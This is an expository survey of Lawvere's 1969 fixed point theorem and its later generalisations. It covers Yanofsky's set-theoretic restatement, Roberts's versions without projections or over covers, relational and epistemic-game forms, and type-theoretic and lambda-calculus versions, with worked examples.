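# Generalizations and refinements of Lawvere's fixed point theorem after 1969

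## Lawvere's theorem, its proof, and Yanofsky's restatement

F. William Lawvere presented his fixed point theorem at a conference in Seattle in 1968 and published it in 1969. It belongs to category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. A fixed point of a map g from Y to itself is an element y with g(y) = y. Roughly, the theorem is that if the members of A can index all the maps from A to Y, then every map from Y to itself has a fixed point. Equivalently, if some map from Y to itself has no fixed point, then the members of A cannot index all the maps from A to Y. This is the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to prove that a set always has more subsets than elements. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory cannot define its own truth, and Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide which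 programs halt all use the same argument.

In a reprint of *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* with a new commentary, Lawvere (2006) recalled that he had wanted to demystify Gödel's and Tarski's results by deriving them from very simple algebra. The algebra consists essentially of one substitution. Later authors have removed or replaced most of the assumptions around it, and whether an assumption can be removed depends on how the original proof uses it.

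### Points, products and exponentials

A category consists of objects and maps between them, with an identity map on each object and an associative rule for composing maps. Sets and functions form a category, as do topological spaces and continuous functions. In the second category, a discontinuous function is not a map.

Objects of a category need not have elements, so category theorists use global points instead. A terminal object, written 1, is an object with exactly one map to it from every object. In the category of sets, any one-element set is terminal. A global point of an object A is a map from 1 to A. For sets, global points correspond to elements, because each map from 1 to A picks out one element of A.

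A product A × B comes with projection maps to A and to B. Any map from X to A and any map from X to B combine into exactly one map from X to A × B. Combining the identity on A with itself gives the diagonal map from A to A × A, which sends x to (x, x). A category has finite products if it has a terminal object and a product for every two objects.

An exponential object Y^A represents the maps from A to Y as an object of the category. It is defined by a one-to-one correspondence, for every object X, between maps from X × A to Y and maps from X to Y^A. In sets, Y^A is the set of all functions from A to Y, and the correspondence turns a function of two variables into a function whose values are functions. A cartesian closed category has finite products and all exponential objects.

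### The theorem and its proof

A map F from A × A to Y can be thought of as a table with a row for each global point a of A. This row is the map F(a, −), which sends x to F(a, x). It represents a map h from A to Y if F(a, x) = h(x) for every global point x of A. The map F is weakly point-surjective if every map from A to Y has a representing row.

**Theorem (Lawvere, 1969).** If there is a weakly point-surjective table F from A × A to Y, then for every map g from Y to Y there is a global point y of Y with g(y) = y.

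For the proof, take any g and define

h(x) = g(F(x, x)).

This is the diagonal map followed by F followed by g, so it is a legitimate map from A to Y and the hypothesis applies to it. Let a be the index of its representing row. Then

F(a, x) = g(F(x, x)) for every global point x of A.

But a is itself a global point of A. Putting x = a gives

F(a, a) = g(F(a, a)),

and y = F(a, a) is the fixed point.

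The index a depends on g, and the proof does not show that either a or y is unique. We can substitute x = a only because indices and arguments come from the same object, which is why A appears twice in the table.

### Cantor's theorem and a missing row

By contraposition, if some map g from Y to Y has no fixed point, then no object A has a table whose rows include every map from A to Y. Cantor's theorem is the case Y = {0, 1}, with g swapping 0 and 1. A function from A to {0, 1} corresponds to a subset of A, the set of elements it sends to 1. Suppose some function q mapped A onto the set of all subsets of A. Then the table with F(a, x) = 1 when x belongs to q(a), and 0 otherwise, would have every function from A to {0, 1} as a row, so the swap would have a fixed point. It has none, so q does not exist. Here the function h from the proof corresponds to Cantor's diagonal set, the set of all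 x that do not belong to q(x).

Higuchi's *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Let A and Y both be {0, 1}, and let F(a, x) be the exclusive-or of a and x, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row a = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row a = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal F(x, x) | 0 | 0 |
| h(x), the diagonal with 0 and 1 swapped | 1 | 1 |

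The four functions from {0, 1} to itself, written as their values at 0 and 1, are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The table's rows are 01 and 10. The construction yields 11, which differs from row 0 at x = 0 and from row 1 at x = 1. The category of sets has all exponentials, so cartesian closure does not guarantee a weakly point-surjective table.

The function 00 is also missing, and the construction yields it when g is the identity, which fixes every element. So a missing row does not show that g lacks a fixed point.

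### Why sets give no useful positive case

Higuchi shows that, for ordinary sets, some table F satisfies the hypothesis exactly when A is nonempty and Y has a single element. If A is empty, there is still one function from A to Y, the empty one, but no index to represent it. If A is nonempty, Y contains at least F(a, a). If Y also had a second element, we could pick distinct y₀ and y₁ and let g send y₀ to y₁ and everything else to y₀. This g has no fixed point, which contradicts the theorem. Conversely, if A is nonempty and Y has one element, there is only one function from A to Y, and every row represents it.

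In sets, then, the only fixed point the theorem gives is the sole element of Y. Its interesting positive applications are in categories with fewer maps, where the g of the last paragraph may not be a map. In one of Higuchi's examples, A and Y are both the collection of all sets of natural numbers, and the only maps are functions for which each element of the output depends on finitely many elements of the input.

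### Agreement at points and equality of maps

Lawvere stated his theorem for a map f from A to Y^A and distinguished two conditions on f. The map is point-surjective if every global point of Y^A is the image of a global point of A. In terms of the table, every map h from A to Y must equal some row F(a, −) as a map. Weak point-surjectivity requires only that h and some row agree at every global point of A. The two conditions are equivalent in sets, where a function is determined by its values, but they can differ in other categories, where an object may have too few global points to distinguish the maps out of it.

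Higuchi's example of such an object is a set with a symmetry. Take sets on which a two-element group acts, with maps that respect the action, and let A = {e, p, q}, where the group's nontrivial element swaps p and q and fixes e. A global point of A corresponds to an element that the swap fixes, so e is the only one. Let Y = A. Three maps from A to itself respect the swap (each sends e to e, and p can go anywhere), and all three agree at the only global point. Any table on A is therefore weakly point-surjective. None is point-surjective, because one global point gives one row and there are three maps to represent. Lawvere's proof still covers this case, since it compares the row with h at a single global point.

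The theorem fails if its surjectivity condition is replaced by the requirement that the map be an epimorphism, the usual categorical counterpart of "onto". A map f is an epimorphism if any two maps that agree when composed after f are equal. The entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* in nLab, a category theory wiki, gives a counterexample in which Y is a circle and A is the natural numbers. Some sequence of points in Y^A comes arbitrarily close to every point of Y^A, which makes it an epimorphism from A to Y^A in the category of spaces concerned. But a rotation of the circle can move every point, so not every map from Y to itself has a fixed point.

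### Finite products are enough

Lawvere's theorem is stated with the exponential Y^A, but the calculation in its proof doesn't use it. Roberts (2021) observes in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* that the proof first converts the map from A to Y^A into a map from A × A to Y, then obtains the fixed point from that map. A category with finite products therefore suffices. nLab credits Yanofsky with emphasizing this version, but it is already in the 1969 paper. Lawvere proved it there by embedding the category in a larger cartesian closed one, then called that proof "somewhat ridiculous" because the direct argument is just as short. He kept exponentials in the main theorem because calling the condition a kind of surjectivity depends on seeing a map from A × A to Y as a family of maps from A to Y.

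From a formal theory, Lawvere builds a category with an object A for the things the theory describes and an object 2 for its sentences. Maps from 1 to A are constants, maps from A to 2 are formulas with one free variable, and maps from 1 to 2 are sentences. Two formulas count as the same map when they are provably equivalent in the theory. The argument does not need an exponential 2^A in this category, which makes it useful in logic. If the theory is consistent, negation is a map from 2 to 2 without a fixed point, since no sentence is provably equivalent to its own negation. A two-variable formula that correctly expressed "the formula with number a holds of x" would be a weakly point-surjective table. So no consistent theory can define satisfaction for its own formulas, and Tarski's theorem about truth follows once the theory can also express substitution.

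### Yanofsky's version in sets and functions

In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003), Noson Yanofsky, a computer scientist at Brooklyn College, restated the theorem using only sets and functions, for readers who know no category theory. He thought too many people had overlooked Lawvere's paper. He calls the negative half Cantor's Theorem and the positive half the Diagonal Theorem. (He and Lawvere both put the index second, so they write F(−, a) for F(a, −).) He also reprints a translation of Cantor's proof, which already uses a function φ(x, z) of two variables, with z as the index, and a function g(x) that differs from φ(x, x) at every x.

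One of Yanofsky's theorems allows the set S of indices to differ from the set T of arguments, provided there is a function β from T onto S. The table is now a function F from S × T to Y, and the missing row is

h(t) = g(F(β(t), t)).

If a row s represented h, one could choose t with β(t) = s and get F(s, t) = h(t) = g(F(s, t)), a fixed point of g. On a grid, the altered entries need not lie on the diagonal, as long as every row contains at least one. Yanofsky uses this to prove a result in complexity theory by Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay, that the classes P and NP differ relative to some oracle, a set whose membership machines can query in one step. In this proof, T is the set of binary words, S is the set of natural numbers, and β sends a word to its length.

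Yanofsky wonders whether arguments of this kind still deserve the name "diagonal", and whether self-reference has any role in them. It seems that they do deserve it. Define a table on T alone by F′(t′, t) = F(β(t′), t). It has the same rows as F, perhaps with repetitions, and its ordinary diagonal is F(β(t), t). The theorem with β is the original one after relabelling: handy, but no stronger. (Yanofsky assumes that β has a section, a map that picks a preimage for every index. Roberts notes that for the fixed-point half it is enough that each index has a preimage.)

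The negative instances fit the scheme with little effort. One names the table and finds a g without a fixed point:

| Paradox or theorem | Indices and arguments | Values Y | Entry F(a, x) | Map g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | natural numbers | 0, 1 | 1 if x is in the a-th set of a proposed list | swaps 0 and 1 |
| Russell | sets | 0, 1 | 1 if x is a member of a | swaps 0 and 1 |
| Grelling | adjectives | 0, 1 | 1 if a describes x | swaps 0 and 1 |
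| Strong liar | sentences | true, meaningless, false | whether a describes x | true to false, the others to true |
| Richard | natural numbers | digits 0 to 9 | x-th digit of the a-th number describable in English | i to 9 − i |

Yanofsky acknowledges that Richard's paradox remains unresolved. The missing number does have an English description, which appears in the last line of the table. For Turing's halting problem, he cannot use sets and total functions, because a program may never return an answer.

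From the positive form of the theorem, Yanofsky derives the diagonal lemma of logic, which says that for every formula E(x) there is a sentence C that the theory proves equivalent to E(code of C), where the code of a sentence is the number that stands for it. He uses the lemma to prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, J. Barkley Rosser's improvement of it, and Tarski's theorem, and to construct Rohit Parikh's sentences, which have only very long proofs although there is a short proof that they are provable. In computability theory he derives the recursion theorem, which says that for every computable way h of transforming programs, some program n computes the same function as h(n). Rice's theorem and the existence of self-reproducing programs follow from it. He remarks that these derivations need only the one function built in the proof to have a representing row, which is less than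 his theorem assumes.

The positive instances also need more care than they get in the paper. In the diagonal lemma, Y is the collection of sentences, with provably equivalent sentences counted as one, and g sends a sentence P to E(code of P). But equivalent sentences have different codes. Higuchi illustrates the problem with a formula like "x = n", where n is the code of one of two equivalent expressions. The formula is true of one code and false of the other, so g gives two incompatible values for a single element of Y and is not a function. The recursion theorem has the same gap, because h may act differently on two programs for the same function. Both theorems are true, and Higuchi proves them by working with codes and programs throughout. Their proofs use the same diagonal calculation as Lawvere's theorem, but they are not literal instances of a result about maps from Y to Y.

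Yanofsky's later books return the subject to categorical language. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (Yanofsky 2022) uses basic category theory to cover the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A preprint with the same title (Yanofsky 2017) treats computation as a functor, a structure-preserving map between categories, that takes descriptions of functions to the functions they describe. The uncomputable functions are those outside its image. The textbook *Monoidal Category Theory* (Yanofsky 2024) includes a mini-course on self-referential paradoxes in the chapter that covers products, one chapter before exponentials.

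### Whether sets lose any generality

The category of sets and functions is a poor setting for Lawvere's theorem, because the positive half of the theorem is trivial there. Yanofsky acknowledges this, and in his positive examples the sets carry extra structure and he allows only functions that preserve it. Even so, structured sets seem less general than an arbitrary category with finite products, whose objects need not be sets.

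Roberts shows that the difference is only apparent. In any category with finite products, we can treat two maps from X to Y as the same whenever they agree at every global point of X. The objects stay the same, composition is still well defined, and products are still products. In the new category, a map is determined by its effect on global points, so each object behaves like its set of global points, with some structure that limits which functions are maps. The global points of A × A are pairs of global points of A, just as in sets. In the example with the swap, A = {e, p, q} becomes a single point, and its three maps to itself become one.

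Lawvere's weak hypothesis and his conclusion both concern agreement at global points, so each holds in the original category exactly when it holds in the new one. His theorem was therefore already about structured sets, and Yanofsky's version is as general as the original if we include his remark about structure. Generalizing further requires changing the setting. Roberts starts from the parts of it that the calculation does not use, namely the projections of the product and the fact that 1 is terminal.

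## Versions without projections, associativity or a full list of maps

### One row instead of all of them

As Yanofsky remarked, the proof of Lawvere's theorem needs rows only for maps of the form h(x) = g(F(x, x)). Roberts fixes the table F and the map g in advance, so he needs only one row.

**Single-row theorem.** If some a₀ satisfies F(a₀, x) = g(F(x, x)) for every point x of A, then F(a₀, a₀) is a fixed point of g.

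Setting x = a₀ proves this. Ordinary sets now have interesting instances. For example, let A and Y both be {0, 1, 2}, and let g fix 0 and swap 1 and 2.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagonal F(x, x) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| g(F(x, x)) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The last line is row 0, so F(0, 0) = 0 is a fixed point of g. Lawvere's hypothesis fails here, as it does for any set Y with more than one element. If g instead sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, the last line becomes 1, 2, 0, which can't be a row because this g has no fixed point.

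The proof uses the hypothesis only at x = a₀, where it says F(a₀, a₀) = g(F(a₀, a₀)), which is already the conclusion. Even the single-row hypothesis nearly assumes what it proves, since if y is any fixed point of g, the one-by-one table with entry y satisfies it. Similarly, *Remarks on Primitive Regulation* (Rosko 2026), which cites Roberts on how little structure diagonal arguments need, proves that a formula equivalent to its own negation exists exactly when some suitable table has the required row. So the theorem is useful when the table is given first and there is an independent reason for it to have the row. In the standard case, the table lists what program a does on input x, and it has the row because we can write a program for h.

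The gap that Higuchi found in Yanofsky's treatment of the diagonal lemma remains when fewer rows are required, because g must still be a map on Y and so can't depend on the codes of sentences. In *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories*, Ikeda (2026) deals with codes directly by adding an abstract form of Gödel coding to a fibration, which is roughly a family of categories indexed by the objects of another category. He proves a fixed point theorem that generalizes the diagonal lemma, and applies it twice to get a categorical form of Löb's theorem, which says that if a theory proves "if A is provable, then A", it proves A.

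### A product that only duplicates

The calculation pairs a with x and duplicates a point, but it never recovers a or x from the pair, so it doesn't need projections. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, note in a footnote that a monoidal category with a suitable diagonal is enough. A monoidal category has a unit object and a two-place product that is associative up to specified isomorphisms. Roberts found that the proof uses neither the unit nor associativity.

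What remains is a category with an operation # that combines objects A and B into an object A # B, and maps u from A to A′ and v from B to B′ into a map u # v from A # B to A′ # B′. It must respect identities and composition. We also choose an object t, and for every object A a map δ_A from A to A # A, such that

δ_B ∘ u = (u # u) ∘ δ_A for every map u from A to B.

This condition is called naturality: applying u and then duplicating is the same as duplicating and then applying u to both copies. Roberts calls the whole structure a pointed magmoidal category with diagonals. A t-point of A is a map from t to A. For F from A # A to Y and t-points a and b of A, write

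F(a, b) = F ∘ (a # b) ∘ δ_t,

which is a t-point of Y. Naturality at a gives F ∘ δ_A ∘ a = F(a, a), the one fact that both of the following proofs need.

**Diagonal theorem.** Suppose g ∘ c ≠ c for every t-point c of Y. Then for every F from A # A to Y there is a map f from A to Y that no t-point of A represents.

Proof. Let f = g ∘ F ∘ δ_A. For any t-point a of A,

f ∘ a = g ∘ F ∘ δ_A ∘ a = g ∘ F(a, a) ≠ F(a, a),

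so f differs from the row of a at a itself.

**Fixed-point theorem.** Suppose a t-point a₀ of A satisfies F(a₀, a) = g ∘ F ∘ δ_A ∘ a for every t-point a of A. Then c = F(a₀, a₀) satisfies g ∘ c = c.

Proof. g ∘ c = g ∘ F ∘ δ_A ∘ a₀ = F(a₀, a₀) = c. The first equality follows from naturality at a₀, and the second from the hypothesis with a = a₀.

Both proofs use naturality only for maps from t to A. Roberts points out that A could therefore be a special object in a category where other objects have no diagonals.

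Yanofsky's variant with different indices and arguments survives too. Take F from A # B to Y and a map p from B to A that reaches every t-point of A. The missing map is f(b) = g(F(p(b), b)). In the positive version, if a₀ represents this f, then c = F(a₀, b) is fixed for any b with p(b) = a₀. (Roberts writes σ for g. His paper misprints both formulas: the one for f lacks σ and has maps that do not compose, and the conclusion reads σ ∘ c = σ where it should read σ ∘ c = c.)

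As with Lawvere's theorem, only points matter, so the entries F(a, b) form an ordinary table of sets, and the fixed-point theorem is just the single-row theorem for that table. The category does add something to the negative half, because the missing f is a composite of maps in the category and so belongs to the same restricted class as the maps we were trying to list.

Roberts also gives a way to build products that aren't associative. In a simple case, A # B is the set of pairs (a, b) where b is in B and a is either in A or an extra symbol ⊥, and the diagonal sends a to (a, a). If A, B and C each have one element, (A # B) # C has three elements and A # (B # C) has four. A table on A # A has an extra row, indexed by ⊥, that the diagonal argument doesn't use.

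### Finite-to-one functions

Roberts opens with an example that has no projections. The objects are countably infinite sets, and the maps are finite-to-one functions, which take each value at only finitely many inputs. The set A × B of pairs is still countable, and the diagonal is one-to-one, so it is a map in this category. But the projection from A × B to A isn't, because it sends infinitely many pairs to each element of A.

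Let F : A × A → ℕ be finite-to-one. The function f(a) = F(a, a) + 1 is also finite-to-one, because it takes the value n + 1 only at the finitely many a with F(a, a) = n. For each a, f differs from the row F(a, −) at a, so f is not a row of F. For instance, if A = ℕ and F(a, x) = a + x, then f(x) = 2x + 1, which differs from the row a + x at x = a.

This argument compares elements, so it needs t = 1. A one-element set isn't countably infinite, so we have to admit finite sets as objects. The set 1 is an object but not terminal, since no function from an infinite set to it is finite-to-one.

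Higuchi considers only infinite sets and takes t = ℕ. A t-point of A is then a sequence in which each element of A occurs only finitely often, and F(a, b) is the sequence with terms F(a(n), b(n)). The theorems hold for this choice but are uninformative, because no table represents any map, and this can be proved without a diagonal argument. If a sequence a represented a map f, then F(a(n), x) would equal f(x) for every n and every x. Since a takes infinitely many values, F would send infinitely many pairs to f(x), which is impossible because F is finite-to-one.

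Another of Roberts's examples is equivalent to sets with partial functions, which may be undefined at some inputs. With t = 1, a t-point of Y is either an element or "undefined", and every g fixes "undefined". The diagonal theorem therefore never applies. This is the right result, because programs list all the partial computable functions. Let F(a, x) be the output of program a on input x, and let a₀ be a program that computes F(x, x) + 1. The fixed point F(a₀, a₀) is "undefined", which means that a₀ runs forever when given its own code.

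### Which logical rules the proof needs

Logicians call a rule structural if it concerns how a proof handles its assumptions, regardless of their content. Weakening allows a proof to leave an assumption unused, exchange allows it to reorder assumptions, and contraction allows it to use one assumption twice. In a category, weakening corresponds to a projection, exchange to a map from A # B to B # A, and contraction to the diagonal. Of these maps, Roberts's setting keeps only the diagonal. He compares it to a logic called the full Lambek calculus with contraction. The match isn't exact, since that logic ignores how assumptions are grouped, while # need not be associative.

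There is a parallel in combinatory logic, which builds functions out of a few basic ones, the combinators, by application alone. The expression xyz means (xy)z. The combinators for composition and duplication are

Bxyz = x(yz) and Wxy = xyy.

Neither discards an input, and neither on its own swaps two. The logician Raymond Smullyan asked whether B and W suffice to build a fixed-point combinator, an f with fx = x(fx) for every x. Statman found one:

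f = B(WW)(BW(BBB)).

To check it, let M = W(B(Bx)). Applying the rules gives

fx = WW(BW(BBB)x) = WW(W(BBBx)) = WWM = WMM = MMM.

Also MM = B(Bx)MM = Bx(MM), so

MMM = Bx(MM)M = x(MMM).

This is an analogy with Roberts's theorem, not a proof of it. Any combinator can be applied to any other, including itself, as in MM. In a category, something has to supply that ability, and in Roberts's theorem the representing row does.

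The proof still needs duplication, which a tensor product alone does not provide. In quantum mechanics, the states of a system are vectors in a Hilbert space, and the tensor product ⊗ combines two systems. A linear map can copy every vector of a chosen basis, sending e₁ to e₁ ⊗ e₁ and e₂ to e₂ ⊗ e₂. But by linearity it sends e₁ + e₂ to e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂, which is not (e₁ + e₂) ⊗ (e₁ + e₂), so naturality fails at that vector. *Quantum measurements without sums* derives this failure from the no-cloning theorem, which says that no quantum operation copies every state. Abramsky (2009), in *No-Cloning In Categorical Quantum Mechanics*, treats cloning and deleting as separate principles. In those terms, Roberts's categories have cloning without deleting. The proof can still work locally when a₀ is one of the basis vectors that the map copies.

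In logic, contraction has a second use after the fixed point has been found. Suppose B is equivalent to its own negation. Deriving "not B" from "B implies not B" uses B twice, which requires contraction. Rosko proves that such a B makes a standard proof system inconsistent. But a collection of accepted formulas that is closed only under modus ponens (from A and "A implies D", infer D) can contain both "B implies not B" and "not B implies B" without containing a contradiction. In that case it contains neither B nor its negation.

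### Fixed points over a cover

So far a₀ has been a particular t-point, but in many categories "there is an a₀" has a weaker meaning. A regular category has finite limits and well-behaved images, enough to interpret statements built from "and" and "there exists". In its internal logic, "there is an element of A" means that there is a map from t to A for some t that covers 1. An object t covers 1 if the map from t to 1 is a regular epimorphism, the version of "onto" that suits these categories. In the category of sets, such a t is a nonempty set, so we can pick an element of it, but in other regular categories t may have no global points.

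The single-row theorem translates well into this logic because it no longer quantifies over all maps from A to Y. Roberts's version takes F from A × A to Y, a map g from Y to Y, and a map a₀ from a cover t of 1 to A, such that

F(a₀(u), x) = g(F(x, x))

as maps from t × A to Y, where u stands for the t-coordinate. Then c(u) = F(a₀(u), a₀(u)) satisfies g ∘ c = c. The fixed point is a map from t, so it may exist only over the cover.

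Sets with a swap, from the previous section, give a small example. Let t, A and Y all be {p, q}, with the swap exchanging p and q. This set covers 1. Let F(a, x) = x, and let g and a₀ both be the identity. The hypothesis holds, so the theorem gives a fixed point c from {p, q} to Y, even though Y has no global points.

The covering condition also excludes a case in which the theorem is trivial. In the forum thread where he first worked out the magmoidal version, David Roberts (2019) noticed that his definition allowed t to be an initial object, which has exactly one map to every object. Y then has only one t-point, and every g fixes it. He saw no obvious way to rule this out without some notion of cover.

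This version assumes products again, but its proof uses only the second projection. Roberts observes that a magmoidal category with diagonals and that projection would be enough. If both projections exist and are compatible with the diagonals, the product is an ordinary categorical product.

### Relations in place of tables

In sets, a relation R on X is a table whose entries are true or false. A regular category may have no object of truth values, so Abramsky and Zvesper state Lawvere's theorem directly for relations. Their predicates on X are subobjects of X, the categorical counterpart of subsets, and a truth value is a subobject of 1. An operator τ replaces g. It turns predicates on any object into predicates on the same object and commutes with substitution. In sets, the four such operators are the identity, negation, "always true" and "always false".

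**Relational lemma.** Suppose that for every predicate P on X there is a global point c of X such that P(c) = R(c, c). Then for every operator τ there is a truth value v with τ(v) = v.

To prove this, let P(x) be τ(R(x, x)) and choose c for this P. Then R(c, c) = P(c) = τ(R(c, c)), where the last step holds because τ commutes with substitution. Higuchi warns that the fixed point is a truth value and that the lemma doesn't provide a subset of X that τ leaves unchanged. Compared with Roberts's version for regular categories, this one drops the object Y but still uses global points.

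### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

Abramsky and Zvesper wanted a relational version because of a paradox in epistemic game theory, which studies what players believe about one another. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler considered a situation in which Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. A contradiction follows whether or not Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

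In the formal model, Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states. The relation R_a(x, y) means that Ann, in state x, considers Bob's state y possible, and R_b(y, x) means that Bob, in state y, considers Ann's state x possible. A player believes a predicate if it holds in every state the player considers possible, and assumes it if it holds in exactly those states, so an assumption is the player's strongest belief.

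Now suppose that for every predicate p on Ann's states, she has a state x₀ in which

1. she considers at least one of Bob's states possible, and
2. in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, Bob assumes p.

Define a relation on Ann's states alone:

R(x, x′) holds if there is a y with R_a(x, y) and R_b(y, x′).

Ann considers at least one y possible in x₀, and every such y has the same row in R_b, namely p. So R(x₀, x′) holds exactly when p(x′) does, and row x₀ of R represents p. This reduces the two-person case to the one-person case, and the relational lemma applies. Ann must consider at least one y possible because otherwise she would believe everything, and her row in R would be empty.

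The paradox is the case where τ is negation. The predicate p(x) is then "not R(x, x)", which holds when every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible rules out her actual state, that is, when Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Since negation has no fixed point, no belief model can satisfy the hypothesis for all predicates. Brandenburger and Keisler showed that none can satisfy it even for the predicates definable in first-order logic.

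The reduction also explains the odd pairing of "believes" with "assumes". Abramsky and Zvesper extend the reduction to chains in which one player believes that a second believes, and so on, until the last assumes p. If the chain returns to the first player, composing the relations along it again gives a single relation to which the lemma applies. "Assumes" provides a row for each predicate at the end of the chain, and each "believes" carries those rows back one step.

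The paradox disappears if the model has fewer predicates. Brandenburger and Keisler built a model that works for predicates defined without negation, and Abramsky and Zvesper obtained several more by general methods. One of these allows only predicates that are sets with fewer than κ elements, where κ is an inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite number. By Cantor's theorem, each player must then have at least κ states, so the complement of a permitted predicate is always too big to be permitted.

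## Constructive and type-theoretic versions

The theorems so far assume that a certain row exists and conclude that a fixed point exists. That conclusion can have three strengths. It may say only that g has a fixed point, give a particular y with g(y) = y, or give a single map fix from Y^Y to Y with g(fix(g)) = fix(g) for every g. In classical set theory with the axiom of choice, we can move freely between the three, but we can't in constructive mathematics or in categories where fix itself has to be a map of the category, for example a continuous one. Which conclusion we get depends on how the rows are supplied.

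### A function that finds rows

Type theory is a foundation for mathematics in which every object has a type, and the functions from A to Y form a type A → Y. Proof assistants such as Agda, which check proofs by computer, use it. Let r be a function from A to (A → Y), so that r(a) is row a of the table. A pointwise section of r is a function s from (A → Y) back to A such that

r(s(h))(x) = h(x) for every h and x.

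In other words, s finds a representing row for each h. Higuchi carries out Lawvere's proof in this setting. Given g, put h(x) = g(r(x)(x)) and a = s(h). Then

r(a)(a) = r(s(h))(a) = h(a) = g(r(a)(a)),

so r(a)(a) is a fixed point. The calculation is the old one, but s now computes a from g, so the proof defines a function fix of type (Y → Y) → Y. The single-row theorem of the previous section, which takes one index for one g, supplies a fixed point of that g only.

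The section s only has to be pointwise, because the proof compares r(s(h)) with h at a single argument. This matters in type theories without function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they have the same value at every argument.

### Existence without a witness

Often we know that r is surjective but have no s. In type theory, surjectivity means that for every h there is truncated existence of an a with r(a) = h, so some a exists, but the proof doesn't give a particular one. We can use such an a only to prove things whose type has at most one element, including another truncated existence. Since each index a of h yields the fixed point r(a)(a), truncated existence of an index yields only truncated existence of a fixed point, unless the type of fixed points of g has at most one element, in which case we can recover the fixed point itself.

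Martín Escardó formalized two versions of the theorem in Agda in 2018. According to Roberts, one assumes an explicit section and gives a fixed point, while the other assumes only surjectivity and gives the truncated existence of a fixed point. The agda-unimath library of formalized mathematics also includes the theorem for surjective maps, in a file that dates from 2022.

The weaker version is enough for negative results, because a contradiction is a statement with at most one proof. A contributor to nForum, the discussion board of nLab, described a formal proof of Cantor's theorem that uses Lawvere's theorem twice. nLab credits the formalization to Escardó. Let Ω be the type of propositions, and suppose there is a surjection from A onto (A → Ω). Applying the theorem to negation gives a proposition p equal to its own negation. In type theory, "not p" is the type p → 0 of functions from p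 to the empty type 0, so the equality gives a surjection from p onto (p → 0). Applying the theorem again, with p in place of A and 0 in place of Y, gives a fixed point of the identity map on 0, which is an element of the empty type.

The same trick works for a universe U, a type whose elements are types, and there the first step yields more. Suppose some r maps A onto (A → U), and let X be any type in U. Sending each type T to (T → X) defines a map from U to U, so some type T equals (T → X). Then T maps onto (T → X), and the second application shows that every map from X to X has a fixed point. Taking X to be empty gives the contradiction. Another contributor replied that, for propositions, unfolding the second application just gives the usual proof: assuming p leads to "not p" and so to a contradiction, which proves "not p" and hence p. This seems right, and applying the theorem twice is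 a matter of taste, since it doesn't make the result stronger.

Contributors to the thread also disagreed about the right constructive reading of point-surjectivity. One thought it should be the existence of a section, another that it should be an epimorphism. Each reading suits a different conclusion. A topos is a category with enough structure to interpret higher-order constructive logic, and its epimorphisms are the maps that this logic regards as surjective. An epimorphism from A to Y^A in a topos therefore gives truncated existence of fixed points, which outside the logic means a fixed point over a cover of 1, as in Roberts's version for regular categories. A section gives a map. (The circle example in nLab, where an epimorphism gives no fixed point at all, is in a category of spaces that is not a topos.)

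### Reflexive objects and fixed-point combinators

Roberts proves the categorical form of the version with a section. Suppose that a map from A to Y^A has a section ℓ from Y^A to A, that Y^Y exists, and that F is the corresponding table. Then fix is a composite of three maps:

Y^Y → Y^A → A → Y, which sends g to h, then to ℓ(h) = a, then to F(a, a).

All three steps are morphisms in the category, so fix is too. In a category of continuous maps, for instance, the fixed point depends continuously on g. The theorem needs only diagonals and the two function objects, so it holds in magmoidal categories that have them. Roberts also gives a version that assumes a map straight from g to the index a, but he concedes that this is close to assuming the conclusion. A section is easier to find independently, because its definition doesn't involve g.

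The case A = Y is the most familiar. A reflexive object C has a map app from C onto its own function object C^C, with a section lam from C^C to C. Every element of C thus acts as a function on C, and every map from C to C has a code in C. These objects are models of the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which λx.M stands for the function that sends x to M and any term can be applied to any other. If we write xy for app(x)(y), the index is a = λx.g(xx), and the fixed point is

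aa = (λx.g(xx))(λx.g(xx)).

This is the Y combinator, the standard fixed-point operator of the lambda calculus, applied to g. Roberts's corollary gives an analogue for reflexive objects in magmoidal categories. He leaves open which weaker calculus would describe them.

Higuchi's example with sets of natural numbers is a reflexive object that we can compute with. A function f is a map in this category if a number m belongs to f(X) exactly when it belongs to f(E) for some finite subset E of X. Complementation isn't a map, because 5 belongs to the complement of the empty set but not to the complement of {5}. So the category does not contain the swap that Cantor's argument needs.

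To code a map as a set of numbers, break it into instructions of the form "if the input contains E, output m". Let Eₙ be the finite set of positions of the 1s in the binary expansion of n, counting from 0 on the right. Since 6 is 110 in binary, E₆ = {1, 2}. Code the instruction with E = Eₙ and output m by the number

⟨n, m⟩ = (n + m)(n + m + 1)/2 + m.

Every natural number codes exactly one instruction, so every set of natural numbers is a program. In the program {14, 98}, the number 14 = ⟨0, 4⟩ codes the instruction to output 4 on every input, because E₀ is empty, and 98 = ⟨6, 7⟩ codes the instruction to output 7 if the input contains both 1 and 2. The program outputs {4} on the empty set, {4, 7} on {1, 2, 9}, and {4} on its own code {14, 98}.

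In general, app(c)(X) is the set of all m such that ⟨n, m⟩ is in c for some n with Eₙ contained in X, and lam(f) is the set of all ⟨n, m⟩ with m in f(Eₙ). The finiteness condition on maps is exactly what makes app(lam(f)) = f. The reverse composite, lam(app(c)), can differ from c. When c is {14, 98}, for example, it also contains redundant instructions such as 19 = ⟨1, 4⟩, "if the input contains 0, output 4". So a map f has many codes, and lam(f) is the largest.

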